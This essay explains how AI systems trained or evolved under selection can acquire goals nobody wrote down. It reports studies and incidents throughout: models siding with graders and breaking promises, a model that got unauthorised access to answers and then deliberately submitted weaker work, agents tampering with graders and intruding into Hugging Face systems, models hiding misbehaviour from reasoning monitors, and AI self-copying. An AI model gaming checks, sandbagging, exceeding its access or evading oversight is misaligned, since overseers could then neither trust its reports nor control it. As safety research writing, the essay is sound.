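Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions. Researchers first demonstrated it in small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to run and jump through a level to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

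Nobody had rewarded reaching the end of the level as such, and the agent was clearly still skilful. But a fixed tendency to move right would produce much the same behaviour as a desire to reach the end. The experiment also provided no way to predict which wrong goal a given course of training would produce.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make that prediction. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents to reach a different object. To test the agents, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, 100 times for each of 276 pairs.

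The agents had never been trained to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the rest. About 90% of these predictions were correct. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage of training, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even if the new goal lacked them.

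Brown and Young's explanation treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal object's value to a target and divides the increase among the object's features. In a simplified version, all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, and the target is 4.

| Stage | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of a red cross | Value of a red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
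| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on red diamonds | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, a red diamond is already worth 2 because it is red. Training only has to add another 2, which it splits between "red" and "diamond". Nothing in this stage lowers the value of "cross". The formula predicts that this agent will go to a red cross instead of a red diamond about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only red diamonds.

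In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages. A version that included only the latest stage did worse. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter much less than which goals the agent has been trained on.

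These results come from one type of network in one type of maze, with a single run for each course of training. They suggest that an old reward can leave a lasting preference after designers replace it. The red cross isn't an unwritten goal in the strict sense, because somebody once rewarded it. An agent that seeks out black crosses after training only on red ones comes closer to having an unwritten goal, although its designers did choose the cross shape.

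### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A language model can acquire a goal that no maze agent could have, because it can know that something is grading it. This goal is reward-seeking, which means acting to please the grader rather than to do the task as intended. Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from loophole exploitation in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game exploited a loophole by going round in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might complete a coding test as its designers want only because it expects the grader to notice cheating.

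A model that cares about the grader's approval and one that cares about the user behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these motives by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that graders prefer one way of writing a list in Python, while users prefer another. The other copy read the reverse. If 70% of the first copy's programs then used the style it had been told graders prefer, and 20% of the second copy's programs used that same style, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

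The researchers avoided simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. They gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because a model that learns what graders like may reasonably infer that users like it too. In a preliminary version without this conflict, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

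Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each model favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that another group had trained to exploit loopholes. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

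They then applied the test to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader. The gap changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. If later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents, that gap should have grown too.

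Another test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish a coding task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
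|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less often when it believed the opposite. It might therefore have scored very well on an ordinary honesty test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a similar change in a test where the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

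However, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The upward trend on the coding tests also varied from one test to another. All the checkpoints came from a single run, so the study can't show how often reinforcement learning has this effect.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't undermine the measurements on o3, but it suggests that the effect doesn't occur in every model.

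In the study, the model's beliefs about the grader changed what it did, which is much stronger evidence of a goal than a high score. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment that came close to altering an evaluator inside the system. The researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When they steered the model against it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

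Even so, reward-seeking is a doubtful example of an unwritten goal. The designers wanted the model to do the task, but they trained it with a grader, and a model that seeks high grades is pursuing something very close to the written score. The forager that sought light had a goal much further from its score.

The test also can't distinguish a model whose final goal is approval from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change it. That other goal could be one that nobody wrote down. Both kinds of model would side with the grader in these experiments, but they might behave very differently once no grader could affect them.

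### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every situation in training. *Physics of RL* asks when reasoning about the grader would win anyway. Its toy model sorts every attempt in a training environment into those that involve such reasoning, a fraction p, and those that rely on skills specific to the environment:

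average reward = p × (reward with such reasoning) + (1 − p) × (reward without it)

If reasoning about the grader earns more reward than skills specific to one environment, training makes that reasoning more common. But those skills improve at the same time, and once they earn just as much, the reasoning stops becoming more common. Reward-seeking may therefore never become common when a model trains on a single environment. Training on several environments changes this if practice at reasoning about the grader in one helps in all the others, while the environment-specific skills don't transfer. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, more varied tasks favoured internal search for a similar reason.

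A simplified calculation illustrates this. Training strengthens reward-seeking slowly while it is rare, because the model seldom tries it. If p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about the grader, the usual gradient rule lowers 1/p by roughly the same amount each round. Suppose that amount is 0.05 per environment and local skills take 1,000 rounds to catch up. With one environment, 1/p falls by 50 in total, so a model that starts at one attempt in 100 ends at only about one in 50. With two environments, 1/p falls by about 100, which is enough for the habit to take over. A model that starts at one attempt in 1,000 needs about 20 environments.

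The simulations in *Physics of RL* also show that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to win out. The relationship is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, and it roughly held when environments varied in how similar they were to each other.

The prediction depends on assuming that reward-seeking starts with an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills. The model also doesn't account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If training penalised long answers, thinking about the grader would have to increase reward by more than the penalty for the added length.

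Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in real training runs make a trait more common. The measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

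The o3 results fit the prediction in *Physics of RL* that varied training favours reward-seeking, but they don't test it, because the checkpoints differed in the amount of training, not its variety. A direct test would train some copies of one model on few environments and others on many, using the same total amount of computation, and then teach each copy conflicting beliefs about graders and users.

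Strategies other than reward-seeking can also work everywhere. Skill at arithmetic transfers widely, and so might honesty if graders reliably reward it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, supplemented a standard training mixture with a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour such as deception and loophole exploitation. Training for these traits only in conversations about health improved behaviour in unrelated areas. In another experiment, training that left out health and science still improved the model's answers about health.

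Prompts to adopt a harmful persona also had less effect on the trained model than on the comparison model, while prompts asking for more helpful health advice worked about equally well on both.

These results show that good behaviour can spread well beyond the tasks used to train it, but not why the model behaved well. A model that had learned to recognise what graders of honesty look for might also improve on many tests of honesty. To tell whether their model had learned this rather than honesty, Jagadeesh and colleagues could give it the documents that Højmark and colleagues used and see whether it stayed honest when it believed that graders reward something else.

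### Deliberately weaker work

A model can also hide how well it can perform. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a report on the model's behaviour and safety. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The model's stated reason concerns whoever might check its work, so this looks like cheating combined with reward-seeking. Avoiding suspicion was probably a means of keeping a good score, not a goal in itself.

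Hidden poor work would be a more likely sign of an unwritten goal if it lowered the model's score without another apparent reason. Suppose a model did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on the same tasks presented differently, and didn't mention it. It might be trying to prevent research it considered harmful, or it might be putting less effort into work that resembled requests it had learned to refuse. In the second case, the reluctance would come from values that people had deliberately trained into it, and only the concealment would be unexpected. A gap that grew during training wouldn't show which explanation was right, since training can strengthen a habit as well as a goal.

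A better test would give the model several ways to affect the outcome. If the model wanted to stop a project and poor coding no longer worked, it should switch to another method, such as recommending that the researchers cancel the experiment. A model that was just generally reluctant to do such work would have no reason to switch.

### Language models tuned by evolution

Engineers can also train a language model with an evolutionary method. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this with models that had billions of weights. In each round, the method makes a small population of copies (30 in their experiments) by adding random noise to all the weights. It scores every copy on the task, then shifts each of the original model's weights in the direction that tended to go with higher scores.

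Evolution strategies lie between the genetic algorithm and ordinary training. They use selection, but no copy has descendants of its own, because the method combines all the copies into one new model at the end of each round. The combined change approximates the direction gradient descent would take to improve the average score of all the nearby models.

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded a model for short answers. Without a penalty for changing too much from the original model, reinforcement learning produced short but meaningless text that earned a high reward. The evolved models gave short answers that still made sense, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are less likely to exploit flaws in the reward because they have to improve many slightly different models at once. A loophole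 that works only with very precise weights will fail in most of those models. For the same reason, selection in a population with many mutations favours genomes that stay fit after small changes.

But many loopholes survive small changes. A tall creature falls over whatever its exact height, and a program that returns an empty list will pass a careless sorting test however it is written. The comparison also covered only the models' text, not their goals. An evolutionary method scores whole models by their behaviour, so it can't distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour during training any better than reinforcement learning can.

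In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined agents that change themselves while in use by updating their own weights, accumulating memories of past work, writing and reusing tools, or revising the sequence of steps they follow. They use "misevolution" for cases where these changes lead to harmful results that nobody intended. In one example, a customer service agent had stored records in which refunds went along with high customer ratings, and it began to offer refunds to people who hadn't asked for them.

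Refunds were a proxy for satisfied customers, much as light was a proxy for food. But the agent may just have copied what its records presented as successful. To test whether it had come to favour refunds for their own sake, someone would need to show it that customers now gave lower ratings after a refund, then see whether it stopped giving them. Most of these agents also don't evolve as the foragers did, because a single agent revises itself rather than competing in a population. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of agents and selects among them, is closer to artificial evolution.

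### Goals that come from human text

A language model is trained on human writing about ambition, loyalty, revenge and the fear of death before any selection begins, whereas an evolved forager starts with random wiring. If the model later appears to act on one of these motives, reinforcement learning may only have strengthened something it had learned from that writing. The result would still be unwelcome, but it would provide little evidence about whether selection can create a goal that was absent from what designers supplied.

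*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes how a language model might acquire goals its designers never wrote down. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers. Training it as an assistant narrows these to one main character, and reinforcement learning can then make that character drift. The essay points out that reward constrains motives even less than actions, since a kind model and one pretending to be kind may write the same answers.

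It also cites experiments on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, come to behave badly in general. The effect largely disappears when the training examples present the insecure code as teaching material. The model writes similar code in both cases, but the reason for writing it implies a different sort of author. This suggests that models' behaviour generalises partly according to what they learned from human text about which traits go together. The essay concedes that no experiment so far has cleanly separated the effect of motives from the effect of actions.

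An experiment with almost no written criteria shows how strong this influence might be. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, reward each of its own answers with a rating from 0 to 9, and training made highly rated answers more likely. Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, half with a question that invited the model to shape itself and half with one that only asked it to grade its answer.

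All 60 runs ended somewhat differently, although they started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One model's outputs expressed love for the universe, another's expressed loyalty to the Party, and another's declared that its answers deserved full marks. Some outputs identified the model as a different AI system. As in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, the written conditions did not determine which preferences would emerge. But the original model had probably learned such characters from its training text, and an early run of high ratings may have been enough to make one dominant. Zhong calls this a toy project. Many of the trained models also answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings are poor evidence that they do.

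The same concern applies to o3. Its early checkpoint already showed a 16-point gap in the promise test, and people write a great deal about exams, inspectors and pleasing the boss. The increase to 78 points indicates that training made beliefs about the grader much more influential, but it doesn't show that training created the interest in graders.

Brown and Young's maze agents avoid this problem because they learned from coloured shapes, not human text. They still kept old preferences and extended them to new objects. However, the agents are too simple to be taught a false belief about their grader.

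A compromise is to give a language model known tendencies before reinforcement learning and track how they change. Geodesic cites Barzdukas and colleagues, who trained language models to have a chosen mixture of behaviours. Reinforcement learning then changed the mixture much as in the toy models, and improvement during training did not always carry over to new conditions. Geodesic proposes a similar test using a harmless quirk that doesn't affect reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins". Varying how often the quirk appears at the start would show how much of a trait's final strength comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already there.

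## What designers can specify when selection does the shaping

A programmer who builds an AI around an explicit formula for rating outcomes can change what the AI pursues by editing the formula. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that designers have no such direct control over a system that evolves. They can influence its values only by choosing the starting population, the method of variation and the rule for copying. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that evolution was a poor way to give machines human values.

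### Chalmers on selecting for actions

Chalmers doubted that systems evolved to maximise their own reproduction would defer to another species such as humans. But he thought designers could have some control by selecting for certain kinds of action, which would produce systems disposed to act in those ways.

His doubt fits worlds like *Tierra*, where programs copy themselves and nothing rewards them for deferring to anyone, but it doesn't fit dogs, because people mostly bred the ones that deferred. Selecting for actions lets designers influence behaviour, but only in the conditions where selection takes place.

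Chalmers also warned that a powerful system could be dangerous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Indifference is also harder to notice than hostility. The light-loving forager is indifferent to food, but this has no visible effect until the food moves.

### Bostrom on writing the criterion

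Bostrom's value-loading problem is how to get an AI to adopt the values people want it to have. *Superintelligence 20*, notes for a reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, lists the methods he considers. Writing the values out by hand seems hopeless to him, because programming languages have no built-in term for something like happiness. Evolution looks more promising at first, since it has produced creatures with human values at least once.

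His main objection is that a powerful search may find a candidate that meets the written criterion but not the expectations of the people who wrote it. They could prevent this with a criterion that captured everything they cared about, but anyone who could write one would already have solved the value-loading problem.

Animal breeding suggests that designers can manage without a complete definition of what they want. Dog breeders had no complete definition of a good dog. They kept the animals they liked and changed course when a litter turned out badly. Similarly, Muir greatly reduced deaths among his hens by selecting whole cages for breeding, without defining peacefulness. But breeders can correct a fault this way only if it shows while they are watching.

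Bostrom is too optimistic in another respect. Even a criterion that captured everything the designers cared about could test candidates only in the situations they met during selection, so the light-seeking forager could still get a perfect score.

*Superintelligence 20* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty. Davis argues that an AI that can manipulate people must already understand what they consider moral. He would therefore tell it to do nothing that most of a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He chooses dead people so that the AI can't change their minds. One member of the reading group replied that the AI could rewrite the books about them instead.

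Designers could now ask a language model to judge each candidate by the standard Davis proposes, which could be easier than defining morality in code. Selection would then favour candidates that the model rates highly, which might include some that had learned what earns a high rating.

Bostrom also considers how people acquire values. A newly hatched chick of some species wants to stay close to the first suitable moving object it sees. The chick inherits this disposition but gets the object from experience, so a small genome can lead to complicated goals. Designers might likewise evolve a learner that takes its goals from the people around it. Bostrom thinks the human mechanism would be hard to reproduce in a machine, though an artificial substitute might work. Designers would also have to control what the learner encounters early on, since a chick can just as easily attach to the wrong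 object.

Bostrom also objects to using evolution on moral grounds. Natural selection involves immense suffering, and a similar process that produced human-like minds might repeat it inside a computer. This concern matters more for evolved agents with complex minds than for foragers made of a few simulated neurons. Avoiding suffering could also conflict with safety, because a harsh, varied world would help designers tell goals apart but would kill many of the agents in it.

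### Who does the selecting

Chalmers's doubt applies when systems reproduce freely, while his remedy applies when people choose which systems to copy. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI developers already amounts to natural selection and will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In their 2025 paper *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfish drives will follow. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people with foresight select for traits such as docility. However, they agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

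In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple organisms.

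The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal in July that AI is domesticated, not feral. A longer version of his reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes and answers several of the paper's arguments. Müller and colleagues say that recent methods such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are moving gradually closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring, so it is still a form of breeding.

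Müller and colleagues argue that breeding AI for intelligence makes it harder to control, because it narrows the intelligence gap that lets people control it. They contrast this with farming, where most of the traits selected for, such as the taste of milk, don't affect control over the animal. Boudry replies that chess programs far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control than before.

Unlike a chess program, which can only choose moves, many newer agents can run commands and reach other computers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a capability evaluation at OpenAI that involved about 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This shows that capable agents can be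 hard to control even if they have no drive to dominate, and it isn't evidence that these agents had one.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about AI models that anyone can download, copy and modify. They think that when so many people choose between variants, the process looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry replies that dogs also came from thousands of breeders with no central plan, and that varied tastes make it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere. He adds that if criminals breed an AI for fraud, the harm comes from what the criminals want.

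Varied tastes among breeders offer less protection against a trait that makes almost all of them more likely to keep an AI. Users with different needs still tend to keep an AI that they find hard to stop using, so that trait could spread even if nobody asked for it. Control over reproduction can also be partial. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes house cats as only partly domesticated, because most of them roam freely and choose their own mates.

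### What breeders can see

Müller and colleagues regard the deception already seen in language models as a sign that people can't tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks these models mostly imitate the deceivers in their training text. To evolve, deception would have to be heritable and help deceptive models outcompete honest ones over many generations, but in practice developers retrain models that deceive. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that deceiving people does not help a deployed model propagate.

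That may be true of a single deployed copy, but a company may choose which model to develop further based on how well earlier copies seemed to behave. Retraining also removes only the deception that developers detect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants deceive clumsily and another 5 deceive in ways the tests miss. Removing the 50 makes the population more honest, but the tests can't catch the 5 that remain. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

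In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even when people stay in control. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants that judging systems this way carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics or embryology.

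Rare failures are still a problem despite the comparison with dogs. Suppose an AI fails disastrously on one task in 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but ten million uses after release would lead to about 1,000. A fault in an AI model is also present in every copy, whereas a dog that bites without warning usually harms one person.

The rejoinder also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, and did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues say this copying did not result from evolution but could lead to an ecosystem. Boudry supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If some escaped anyway, he would expect a long arms race, as with computer viruses, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

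Such an arms race could still do great harm. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove evolving AI would favour the variants best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Earlier breeding might limit the damage. A reader of Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. This supports Chalmers's point that initial conditions matter, although it doesn't show how long their influence would last.

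Boudry's argument, which is mainly about selfishness and dominance, gives some reason to doubt that breeders will produce those drives by accident. But the light-loving forager is neither selfish nor dominant, and it could evolve even if a breeder controlled every birth. Keeping people in charge of copying therefore doesn't rule out other unwritten goals.

### When AIs design their own successors

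In the breeder scenarios so far, people have chosen among variants produced by mutation or by a language model. Harris studies what happens if AI systems design their own successors and people decide only how much computing power each system's descendants receive. That allocation is the fitness function. People can refuse to run a proposed successor, but they can't control what the AI proposes.

In his model, each program is a point on an endlessly branching tree. Program m proposes program n with probability Q(n, m), and f(m) is the fitness that people give m. The expected amount of n in the next generation is then:

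next amount of n = sum over all m of Q(n, m) × f(m) × current amount of m

Fitness can fall to zero in this model if each program designs just one successor and every successor is slightly worse, because people have nothing better to choose. A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, roughly the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Designers who judged only the current programs would prefer A, but after three generations A's line has grown to 3 and B's to 4, and B's keeps doubling.

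Harris then adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have a fixed minimum chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes more copies like itself. If there is also a finite limit on the fitness programs can reach, average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

Locking works because it preserves a good design even if the program's other successors are worse. If locked copies with a fitness of 2 and locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 start out in equal numbers, the fitter copies outnumber the others by about 170 to one after 100 generations. Programs that are still redesigning themselves can be just as fit, but they keep losing a share of their offspring to locked copies, so locked copies eventually take over.

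The theorem covers fitness, not goals. If two programs both reach the maximum, one by pursuing what people want and the other by pursuing something that correlates with a high score, the locking condition preserves both and would copy the unwritten goal as faithfully as the intended one.

Reaching the highest fitness also doesn't guarantee safety, because one bad program might cause a catastrophe even if almost all the others are good. When fitness has no upper limit, good programs might not even remain the majority. A new program could be so fit that its descendants outnumber all the older locked copies, even though most of its own successors are useless.

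### Deception and objective scores

Harris also models an AI whose fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from genuine capability and the other from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Under locking and bounded fitness, both parts rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can add up to 10 points and deception up to 3, the fittest program scores 13. It multiplies 1.3 times as fast as an equally capable honest program, so if the two start out equally common, it is nearly 14 times as common after ten generations.

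The result depends on deception not lowering a program's score. If the best deceiver had to give up 4 points of capability, it would score only 9, and the honest program would win. Designers could try to lower deceivers' scores by making deception difficult or by severely penalising it when they find it. But a program that could deceive them with little loss of score would still have the advantage.

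Harris suggests that reproduction should depend on bounded, objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. If impressing people doesn't help a program reproduce, selection won't favour programs that deceive them. He acknowledges that programs might still exploit loopholes in the criteria.

Objective scores can have loopholes, as when an empty list passed a sorting test. Under Harris's assumptions, average usefulness approaches that of the programs with the highest reachable fitness. Those programs may be useless if loopholes earn the highest scores.

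Capping the score at what a good honest solution should earn could help. Harris's theorem needs only some finite limit, but this cap would be low enough that an exploit would score no higher than a good honest solution. Selection would then no longer favour the exploit, although it would not remove it either. The cap is hard to choose when nobody knows how good an honest solution can be.

Automatic scoring also doesn't keep people out of the process for long. They read the results, look for loopholes and change the scorer, as engineers did in almost all the earlier cases. Candidates that hide an exploit from them will then last longer than those that use it openly, so selection can favour deceiving people even when their judgement doesn't directly affect the score.

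### When people's responses change too

Harris treats human decisions as a fixed fitness function and leaves out both communication between AIs and the ways AIs and people might respond to each other. In Lo and Zhao's model, people and AI systems affect each other's growth. An aligned AI instance uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to copy itself. Helping people therefore immediately reduces the number of copies an instance can make. The benefits may also go to everyone, including AIs that didn't help.

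Selection can still favor alignment because the instances in one lineage share software and computers, which may all fail at once. If people mainly restore the instances that helped them, aligned instances help the lineage survive such a failure. Suppose a self-directed instance leaves two copies in a normal generation and an aligned instance leaves one. In one generation out of four, a shared failure wipes out the lineage, and people restore only the aligned instances. An entirely self-directed lineage disappears, while an entirely aligned one stays the same size. A lineage in which half of each generation is aligned grows to about 1.7 times its size every four generations (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5).

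This advantage depends on people knowing which instances to restore. If they restore half of all instances at random, the self-directed lineage grows by a factor of 4 (2 × 2 × 2 × 0.5), while the mixed lineage still grows by a factor of only 1.7. The advantage also disappears if AI systems can restore themselves, or if there are so many that people can help only a few. People may also stop checking, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

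Punishing self-directed behaviour can help, but Lo and Zhao find that strong penalties can favour evasion when people's judgement is imperfect. This could happen if people sometimes penalise aligned instances by mistake. For example, if they penalise 90% of self-directed instances and 10% of aligned ones, while a third kind always evades the penalties but uses resources to do so, a large enough penalty would leave the third kind better off than the other two.

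| Copies lost when penalised | Self-directed | Aligned | Evading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The last three columns show the average number of copies that each kind of instance leaves. A weak penalty favours self-directed instances, a strong one favours evaders, and a narrow range in between favours aligned instances.

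Lo and Zhao also find that alignment created by restrictions can gradually disappear after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way. This resembles van Hateren's prediction that assigned goals will drift towards reproduction in agents that copy themselves freely. Even if some alignment persists, it may not be enough for humans to survive alongside a growing AI population. In the model, however, AI systems can't eliminate humanity as long as they need people to recover from failures.

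Both models deal with behaviour, and a designer can't use either to determine what an aligned system wants. A lineage could help people because it values their welfare or because helping gets it restored, and selection would favour both motives equally until people stopped restoring it. The models also rest on simplifying assumptions that no one has yet tested on real populations of AI systems.

### The designer's options

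Designers can start by varying the environments in which selection takes place. Suppose food grows in the dark in one trial out of ten, and foragers leave copies in proportion to what they eat. A light-lover gets 10% less food than a food-lover. If the two kinds start out equally common, food-lovers outnumber light-lovers by about 190 to one after 50 generations. But this removes only the taste for light. If every pellet is warm because the designers didn't think to vary the temperature, a taste for warmth can survive. More varied tasks may also favour internal planning or reward-seeking, as the mathematical models suggested.

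When candidates can harm each other, designers can score whole groups instead of individuals, as Muir did with hens. This doesn't help with an unintended goal that all members share. If the food is under lamps, a group that seeks light eats as well as a group that seeks food.

Another option is to select directly for the right values, for instance by copying only foragers that leave the lamps when the food moves. The test then becomes part of the fitness function, and selection favours anything that passes it. Ofria's digital organisms passed his test by behaving differently in the test environment. Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a false pass. Suppose a test misses a bad goal one time in 20. If designers run evolution 20 times and get a bad goal every time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. They should keep a separate test that plays no part in selection. If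 a candidate fails it, they should change the set-up, because trying more candidates would turn that test into another selection rule.

Designers can also test an evolved system under changed conditions before releasing it. Chalmers suggested watching new systems in simulated worlds before giving them access to the real one. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes shutdown tests, specified in advance, to check that a system still accepts correction in conditions unlike its training. For a forager, designers could block the usual route or make it choose between food and the thing they suspect it wants. These tests can reveal goals that did not show up in the system's scores, but they can miss rare failures and goals that nobody suspected. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently afterwards.

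Some evolved agents have a reward function that people can read. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, the inherited weights showed which prey found the sight of predators rewarding. A designer who finds such a weight can set it to zero, let new agents learn with the edited reward and see whether their behaviour changes. The edit might make them worse at surviving, because a reward that seems odd can make up for something an agent doesn't know. Even a fully readable reward doesn't determine what an agent pursues after learning from it, and many evolved networks have no separate reward to read.

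Agents built on language models have other parts that people can inspect. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of each agent's instructions, memories, tools and modifications to its model. If an agent started giving unwanted refunds, for example, developers could look for the first version that did this and see what had changed. The records would be less useful if the cause lay in the model's weights, which people can store but can't easily interpret.

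Finally, designers can stop selection before deployment. Rana and Singh would bar agents from obtaining cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to revoke any variant. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would be hard to do with models that people can download and modify. Stopping selection also does not remove goals that have already evolved, and the agent may keep learning.

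It can also be hard to tell whether selection has stopped. Rana and Singh would look for copying, inherited changes, sources of variation, selection pressures and access to outside systems. An assistant that rewrites its own instructions and passes the most successful versions to new copies of itself could still be evolving even if its developers have frozen the model's weights.
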